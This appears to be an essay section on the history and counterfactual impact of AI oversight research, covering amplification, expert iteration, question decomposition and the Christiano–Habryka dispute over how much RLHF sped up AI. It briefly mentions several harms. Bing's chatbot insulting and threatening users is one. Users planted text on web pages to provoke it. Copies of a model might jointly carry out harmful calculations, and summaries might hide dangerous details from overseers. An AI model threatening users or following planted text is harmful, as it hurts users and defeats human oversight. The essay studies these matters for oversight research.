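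Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the analogy in a critique published by MIRI. He argued that people understand why running tree search for longer finds better moves, but nobody has a similar understanding of a large group of copies that answer one another's questions. Each copy might mean well and still carry out one step of a harmful calculation that none of them understands. If Yudkowsky is right, the part of amplification least likely to work is this exchange among copies, which expert iteration lacks.

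### Who came first

| Date | Published by | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Christiano | A person judges an agent's actions with the agent's own help, so that both improve together |
| January 2016 | Christiano | The ideal case, a machine that perfectly imitates a person who can consult the machine |
| October 2016 | Christiano | *Capability amplification*, with the example of salt and sugar |
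| May 2017 | Anthony and colleagues | Expert iteration, tested on Hex |
| October 2017 | DeepMind | AlphaGo Zero |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues | Iterated amplification, tested on five toy tasks |

Christiano has priority by more than two years if a description in words is enough. Anthony's team shows no sign of having read him. None of their 21 references is to his work, and they explain their method by comparing it with human thinking, in which fast intuition guides slow analysis and then learns from it. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, funded them, and Amazon supplied computing credits. Christiano's work on *Capability amplification* had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

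Anthony and colleagues write that DeepMind developed the loop independently of them. The dates support this. DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper before Anthony and colleagues released the first version of theirs, and that version came out before anyone outside DeepMind could read about AlphaGo Zero. One possible channel between the groups was David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work and was also a professor at University College London.

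DeepMind's safety researchers had written the 2017 RLHF paper with Christiano, so someone could have mentioned his posts to Silver's team, but the team hardly needed them. Its earlier program, AlphaGo, had already combined neural networks with tree search in 2016, and training the network on the results of the search was a natural next step.

The training loop was already decades old. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its quick estimate of a position towards the value it found by looking further ahead. Mathematicians had a general version, called policy iteration, by 1960. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration that looks several steps ahead in each round instead of one. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues similarly compared both iterated amplification and expert iteration to dynamic programming, the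 1950s technique behind policy iteration, with neural networks in place of tables of values.

Two capabilities teams reached the loop within months of each other, starting from methods nearly 60 years old. This is unusually clear evidence that researchers would have had the loop in 2017 even if Christiano had written nothing.

His posts probably couldn't have made it happen sooner anyway, because a reader who followed his advice would not have tested the loop on a board game. In 2016 he wrote that capability amplification was unlikely to be a good direction for machine learning researchers interested in alignment, and might better suit people with a philosophical focus.

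Christiano also seems to have expected capabilities researchers to supply the learning algorithm. In slides from January 2017, he said that he wanted to make aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", and a line of code on one slide imports reinforcement learning from a module named "capabilities" (Christiano, 2017). That made AlphaGo Zero good news for him, and he called it a proof of concept for his alignment strategy. He did not claim to have had the idea first. A year later, he and his co-authors described their contribution as showing that a similar process could work when the goal was only implicit in how someone splits and recombines questions.

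### The loop in reasoning models

Language models gave the loop a new use. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. It works as follows:

1. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions with known answers.
2. For questions it gets wrong, it sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
3. The researchers keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer and discard the rest.
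4. They train the model on what they have kept, without the hints, and start again.

Here the improvement comes from filtering instead of looking ahead, and the known answers provide the check on results that the rules provide in Go. Zelikman's team named expert iteration as an inspiration.

When Uesato and colleagues used this method on school mathematics later that year, they credited Silver's and Anthony's teams with the loop and did not cite Christiano's 2018 paper for it. They knew the paper, since Irving was on their team and they cited it elsewhere for the idea that AI systems could help people understand what they are supervising. They apparently regarded the loop and the help for human judges as separate contributions.

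DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model follows the same pattern. The researchers named AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as the inspiration for a tree search that they tried and abandoned. They also collected good solutions from a partly trained model and trained the next model on them. For most of the mathematics and programming, good solutions were those that reached a known answer or passed a test.

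Christiano has a stronger claim to the version of the loop that works without a score, but capabilities researchers also developed it. In October 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues, working at Google, had a large model answer each question many times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on the reasoning that led to that answer. This raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 74.4% to 82.1% without using any known answers. Their motive was practical, since questions with reliable answers are expensive to collect.

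That was four years after the 2018 paper. Voting is also a poor substitute for a person's judgement. If most of the model's attempts overlook the valve on page 12, the majority answer will leave it out too, and the next model will be more confident in the mistake. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published two months later, is closer to Christiano's proposal. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using principles that people wrote, then learns to give the rewritten answers directly. But Amodei runs Anthropic, so this method doesn't show what would have happened without the oversight programme.

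### Breaking questions into parts

Amplification also depends on splitting hard questions into easier ones. Programmers have written "divide and conquer" algorithms since the 1940s, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, split some clues into separate facts to look up. The general idea therefore predates oversight research. Oversight researchers contributed the question of how much this method can solve when the pieces are small and nobody sees the whole problem.

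Ought called this factored cognition and tested it on people. In one experiment, programmers took turns on a problem. Each had about ten minutes and only the notes and code the others had left.

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano had described a case where this looks very hard. A large team has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. No member can learn the theory in a day, so the team would somehow have to spread the understanding across its members, who would still have to write correct sentences about it.

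In 2021, an OpenAI team that included Christiano and Leike tried a more manageable task. They trained a model to summarize short passages of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge a higher-level summary by comparing it with the summaries below it, without reading the novel. The model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of the books.

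The engineer would have reason to worry about this method, because a summary of page 12 might leave out the valve and a summary of page 87 might leave out the pump, since each looks harmless on its own. Anyone working only from the summaries couldn't then discover that the two are dangerous together.

The book project belongs to the oversight programme by staff and by its stated purpose, which was to help people supervise work they couldn't easily check. Similar methods that appeared soon afterwards had other sources:

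- Least-to-most prompting, from May 2022, has a model list simpler questions and answer them in order, using each answer in the next. It came from the group at Google that had introduced chain-of-thought prompting four months earlier, and its authors took the name from educational psychology. On a test of turning commands into sequences of actions, it raised accuracy from 16% to over 99%.
- Decomposed prompting, from October 2022, sends each part of a task to a separate prompt written for that kind of work, much as a program calls functions from a library. Some of its authors, at the Allen Institute for AI, had published a system for splitting questions in 2020, a year before OpenAI's book summaries.
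- Recursive language models, from 2025, store a long text outside the model, which writes code to search it and calls copies of itself to read pieces. The developers, at MIT, compared this with the way databases handle more data than fits in memory.

The last of these closely resembles a scheme in Christiano's 2016 post. He described agents that share a large external memory, run programs on it, create new agents, and send them questions with pointers to the relevant data. The MIT team could have read the post, which had been public for nine years. But their design was an obvious one to try once models could write code and had trouble with long texts, and no model in 2016 could have used it.

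So the oversight researchers' early start on splitting questions seems to have made little difference to how models answer them. As in the prompting methods, the parts in the book project helped a model find an answer, but they also helped a person judge it. Capabilities researchers had little need for help with judging answers while they could score their systems on questions with known answers.

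### If nobody had written the posts

AlphaGo Zero, STaR and the prompting methods would probably have appeared on the same dates without Christiano's posts. His counterfactual credit for the loop is therefore close to zero, even though his posts came first by two years. For the same reason, he isn't to blame for speeding up the reasoning models that companies now train with similar loops, since amplification didn't speed them up.

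Without amplification, the largest losses would have been inside the oversight programme. Debate and ARC's work on latent knowledge both grew out of work on amplification. Either might have arisen in another way, though probably later. A funder can credit amplification for both, but would be double-counting if they also treated them as separate successes.

The field would also have lacked a worked-out version of the loop in which a person's judgement replaces the score. Huang's method suggests that capabilities researchers would have stopped relying on known answers by 2022 or so, and the cost of collecting such answers would soon have led others to let models judge their own work. Keeping a person in charge of that judgement, and using the model to help them judge better, is a more specific aim, and without the programme it might have taken another five years to emerge, when companies had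 run out of tasks they could score automatically. That is a long lead, but so far the evidence for its value comes from toy problems and summaries of novels.

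## Learning from human feedback: the case argued in public with numbers

Amplification and debate both need people's judgements to train a neural network, and these are expensive to collect. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training on human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. He worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020 to show that the basic version worked and to get people working on its failures. Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate.

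So RLHF's purpose makes it part of the programme, even though it can't by itself help a judge who misses the valve on page 12. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) set out a similar plan from DeepMind's safety team, in which people would use systems trained from human feedback as assistants when judging harder tasks.

RLHF is also the idea that critics most often blame for speeding up AI, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work in an online post. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, disputed much of the post's argument in the comments, and both gave numbers.

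### Tetris and robot swarms

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) taught a program to play Tetris by having a person watch and signal approval or disapproval. The program fitted a model that predicted the person's response to each possible move, then chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. The best self-taught program cleared over 580,000, but only after 3,000 games.

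Earlier researchers had also used human feedback as a reward, for example to train robot dogs. Knox and Stone's new step was to fit a model of the feedback, which RLHF researchers now call a reward model.

Knox and Stone's program used only the predicted response to its next move, because they assumed the trainer already allowed for long-term effects. Christiano's approval-directed agents of 2014 rely on the same assumption, and so does MONA. Knox and Stone wanted to make teaching easy for people who can't program, and their argument did not involve tampering.

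Two teams then presented methods for learning from comparisons at the same European conference in 2011. One paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, came from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its sequel, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains that numerical rewards are often unavailable or arbitrary. The other paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, was by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who worked in France and had swarms of robots in mind. An expert can recognize good behaviour in a swarm but can't easily write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do.

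In their method, the robot shows the expert a new behaviour, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The robot then updates a score for behaviours,

$$J(u) = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_Du_D$$

where each u is the share of time that the robot spends in one kind of situation, as its sensors and motors record it, and the weights w are fitted to the expert's rankings. A year later, in *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers made the robot choose more informative behaviours to show. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn two standard test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment.

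All of these researchers had reasons to want the method that didn't depend on concern about powerful AI. By 2012 they had published the whole loop of asking people for judgments, fitting a score to their answers and training a system to increase that score. Christiano wrote his first post on the subject in 2015.

### What changed in 2017

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their way of asking people for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson's team. The formula that turns scores into predicted preferences dates from 1952. The paper thus claims much less for Christiano than people who call him the inventor of RLHF, as they often do. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, for instance, list the question of whether he regrets inventing it.

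The 2017 team names scale as its key contribution. Akrour's team had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and a score linear in hand-chosen features. The 2017 team used neural networks for both the behaviour and the reward, and its simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom.

They also replaced whole runs with clips of one or two seconds, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team with less than ten times as much human work. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so judging the 700 comparisons for a robotics task took under an hour. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it's unclear how to write a reward by hand. Collecting new comparisons throughout training stopped the system from exploiting flaws in an outdated reward model.

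Without the 2017 paper, this step would probably have come no more than about a year later. By February 2018, engineers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas had extended TAMER to deep learning, according to Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning* (2018). They could have read the 2017 paper, which had come out eight months earlier, but Stone had been working on human feedback for a decade, and reinforcement learning researchers were already moving to deep networks.

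### From robots to chatbots

Applying the method to language models was a separate, slower step. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype with an older type of network, but it wasn't promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team trained a model to write summaries that people liked. Ryan Lowe then led the work to turn the method into a product, InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022.

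Natural-language researchers at Darmstadt, outside the programme, also trained summarizers by reinforcement learning on people's preferences in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 system, by Florian Böhm and colleagues, learned a reward from human ratings of about 2,500 summaries, and the paper came out in the same month as OpenAI's first results. The Darmstadt team could have read Christiano's 2017 paper, but researchers at their own university had helped develop the preference-based methods of 2011.

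The idea of using a learned reward to train a language model would have existed by about 2019 anyway. It's much less clear whether anybody would have spent the money to apply it to a model the size of GPT-3.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano thinks RLHF was certain to come sooner or later. He thinks it was good to have it early, so that people could get on with the problems it doesn't solve and would adopt a fairly clean method instead of a collection of hacks. He also thinks that if his own team hadn't existed, John Schulman's would have built RLHF for ChatGPT, or something equally good. Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to Patel, who interviewed him for his podcast. Christiano argues that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway.

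In a footnote added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that this work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). His estimates also cover his part in OpenAI's early training of language models. He thinks safety-minded people's involvement in that training is a better reason to blame them than RLHF is.

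### Habryka's objections

Habryka thought that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that the work was bound to happen. He argued that no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT except Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

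Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an example either. Schulman had safety motives, and Habryka guessed that Schulman would have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka also complained that the argument had changed. He said defenders of RLHF research had earlier told him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them. He recalled, though he wasn't sure of the details, that Christiano had thought RLHF unlikely to matter much commercially, since otherwise capabilities researchers would already be working on it. If that's right, ChatGPT's success counts against the claim that others were about to do the work, because it suggests they had overlooked something valuable. Christiano answered that his team began before there was much money in it, and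 that others would have done the work once there was.

Before ChatGPT came out, and so without hindsight, Christiano wrote in a discussion of InstructGPT that companies were adopting RLHF more quickly than they otherwise would, and he counted this as a success. He didn't say how much sooner they were adopting it. Another participant worried that companies would adopt RLHF anyway to avoid embarrassing products, in which case safety researchers were helping them reach the market sooner.

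### Ten billion dollars

Habryka's first number was that ChatGPT had an effect equal to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable, so Habryka showed how he got there:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, if one counts what large companies such as Google spend internally.
2. The total can swing by about half from year to year.
3. About half of that swing depends on which products succeed, which leaves $50–125 billion.
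4. ChatGPT was the most successful AI product so far, so it could easily account for 8–20% of this, or $10 billion.

Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of investment. Under the broader definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and he was happy to agree. He estimated that this would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

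Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. That multiplier alone raises Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from follow-on investment and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

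These figures are for ChatGPT, though, and RLHF was only one of its ingredients. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers:

$$\text{weeks due to RLHF} = W \times s \times n$$

W is the number of weeks by which ChatGPT brought AGI forward, s is the share of W that OpenAI would have lost by using the next best training method, and n is the chance that nobody else would have supplied RLHF in time.

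| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ChatGPT (W) | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share due to RLHF (s) | Small; good example dialogues would have done nearly as well | At least half |
| Chance that nobody else would have supplied it (n) | Low | High |

If n is close to 1, Habryka's numbers give at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Christiano gave no figures for s and n, but values of 10% and 50% would put his estimate between a third of a day and a day and a half. Their estimates differ by a factor of four to eight for ChatGPT and 40 or more for RLHF, so most of the disagreement about RLHF is about s and n. These are also easier to check than the date of AGI.

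### Who else had a pipeline

Habryka's claim about other laboratories needs correcting, but the correction doesn't help Christiano much.

| Who | Use of human feedback before ChatGPT | Tie to the oversight programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A chatbot trained with RLHF (April 2022) | Founders from OpenAI, including Amodei |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF (September 2022) | Irving worked on it |
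| Google | LaMDA, a chatbot that chose among replies using learned ratings (January 2022) | None obvious |
| Darmstadt | Summarizers trained on people's preferences (2018–2019) | None obvious |

DeepMind did have a pipeline, and its November 2022 work on mathematics also trained models against human labels. But DeepMind fails the test of independence as clearly as Anthropic does, because half of the people who wrote the 2017 paper worked there, and the collaboration continued. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2018 follow-up that Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote with Irving and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI.

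Google is the more informative case. Its team had crowdworkers rate LaMDA's replies for safety and quality, trained the model to predict those ratings, and used the predictions to discard unsafe replies and pick the best of the others. That amounts to a reward model, though Google used it only to select replies and training data. By early 2022, a large company with no obvious tie to the programme had built most of the RLHF pipeline, except for the reinforcement learning step.

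Habryka is right that Schulman can't count as an independent source, since he had helped write the 2016 paper that named scalable oversight. But without the programme, Schulman would still have been at OpenAI in 2021, with GPT-3 to work on. He was known for inventing reinforcement learning algorithms, one of which his colleagues used in the 2017 paper, and he would almost certainly have thought of using one of them to train GPT-3. He might have lacked a working example, and the software and experienced colleagues that Irving's team had left behind.

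### What reinforcement learning added

Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a direct comparison between imitation and RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which it released days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because ordinary users could easily access it and talk to it directly, and because it showed them how much language models had improved since they last looked.

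The comparison is hard to interpret. Other commenters pointed out that the "good answers" used to train text-davinci-002 included model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had also learned from human feedback, just without reinforcement learning. OpenAI might also have trained the model's successor on newer data. One commenter suspected that the two methods differ little in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. That difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but a test on ordinary questions could miss it.

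Bing's chatbot seemed to confirm this, but it is weak evidence about RLHF because it differed from ChatGPT in many ways. Microsoft released it in February 2023 with OpenAI's technology, and it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took it as a picture of ChatGPT without RLHF and called it economically unviable, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter argued that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot kept repeating itself and neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA did. Bing's chatbot also read web pages, where users planted text to provoke it. A month later Microsoft revealed that it ran on GPT-4, a stronger model.

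Schulman has since told Kara Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so nobody there was very excited about the weaker model. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested it liked it, but none raved. He thinks it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, perhaps because it made things up less often, just enough to make it useful, and because people showed one another what to do with it. The ease of use and the sharing support Christiano. The drop in errors could support Habryka if RLHF caused it, but a better underlying model would also have reduced errors.

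Two 2023 reports from Meta give better evidence than Bing does, but they support different conclusions. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People rated its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, although the two models were built on different base models. This suggests that OpenAI could have made a likeable chatbot from example dialogues alone.

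Two months later, Hugo Touvron and colleagues described how they had trained Llama 2. Many of them had at first preferred supervised examples and considered reinforcement learning unstable and rather obscure, but they found it highly effective for its cost. Their frank account suggests that without OpenAI's example, a capabilities team with every reason to look for the best method would have started with supervised training and might have stayed with it for a year or two.

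### Could it have waited?

Christiano himself gave what he considers the most compelling argument that his early work achieved little. He had expected debate and methods for splitting up questions to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work that RLHF was supposed to make possible didn't go well even with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He conceded that he could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models.

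This removes much, but not all, of the value of having RLHF in 2019. Christiano also wanted people to gain experience turning theory into working systems, and to see real failures instead of arguing about imagined ones. Some engineers who learned the method early were well placed to use it when the models improved.

Small models reduce the harm of an early start too, because hardly anybody would have paid for a chatbot in 2019. Suppose that RLHF came L months early, and that each month of having it was worth b to safety research and cost c by speeding up AI. The net effect is

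$$L \times (b - c)$$

Before about 2021, both b and c were small. The lead that matters is the part that remained once models were good enough to sell and to use in experiments on oversight.

The formula also shows why neither side gains by arguing only about whether others would have developed RLHF. If others would have developed it in the same month, L is zero and there is nothing to praise or blame. A longer lead increases both the benefit and the harm without changing which is larger. That depends on b and c, which the two men also disagree about. Christiano thinks holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models were, making later progress more abrupt. Habryka fears that RLHF lets companies train away visible faults while leaving deeper ones in place.

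One commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it had no effect, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by improving capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something sooner or in a different form is an effect, and he thinks it's the main effect of most science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, nobody who scaled up language models would have affected the arrival of AGI, since somebody else would have scaled them up eventually. Christiano also argued that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

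He is right about this, but his point implies that his team's work sped up both thinking about the limits of human feedback and the training of chatbots. If it got laboratories to consider those limits a year earlier, it probably also gave them a better training method for much of that year.

Judging by the evidence from Google and Meta, the programme probably brought forward the use of reinforcement learning on human feedback in large language models by one to two years. Without it, a chatbot that the public liked would have been delayed by less than that, perhaps arriving within six months of ChatGPT's actual release, because supervised examples and learned ratings already provided much of the same benefit. Habryka's figure for RLHF therefore looks too high, since it makes little allowance for substitutes. Christiano's estimate of a few days could still be too low if, as the Llama 2 team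 found, reinforcement learning was the cheaper way to make a good product.
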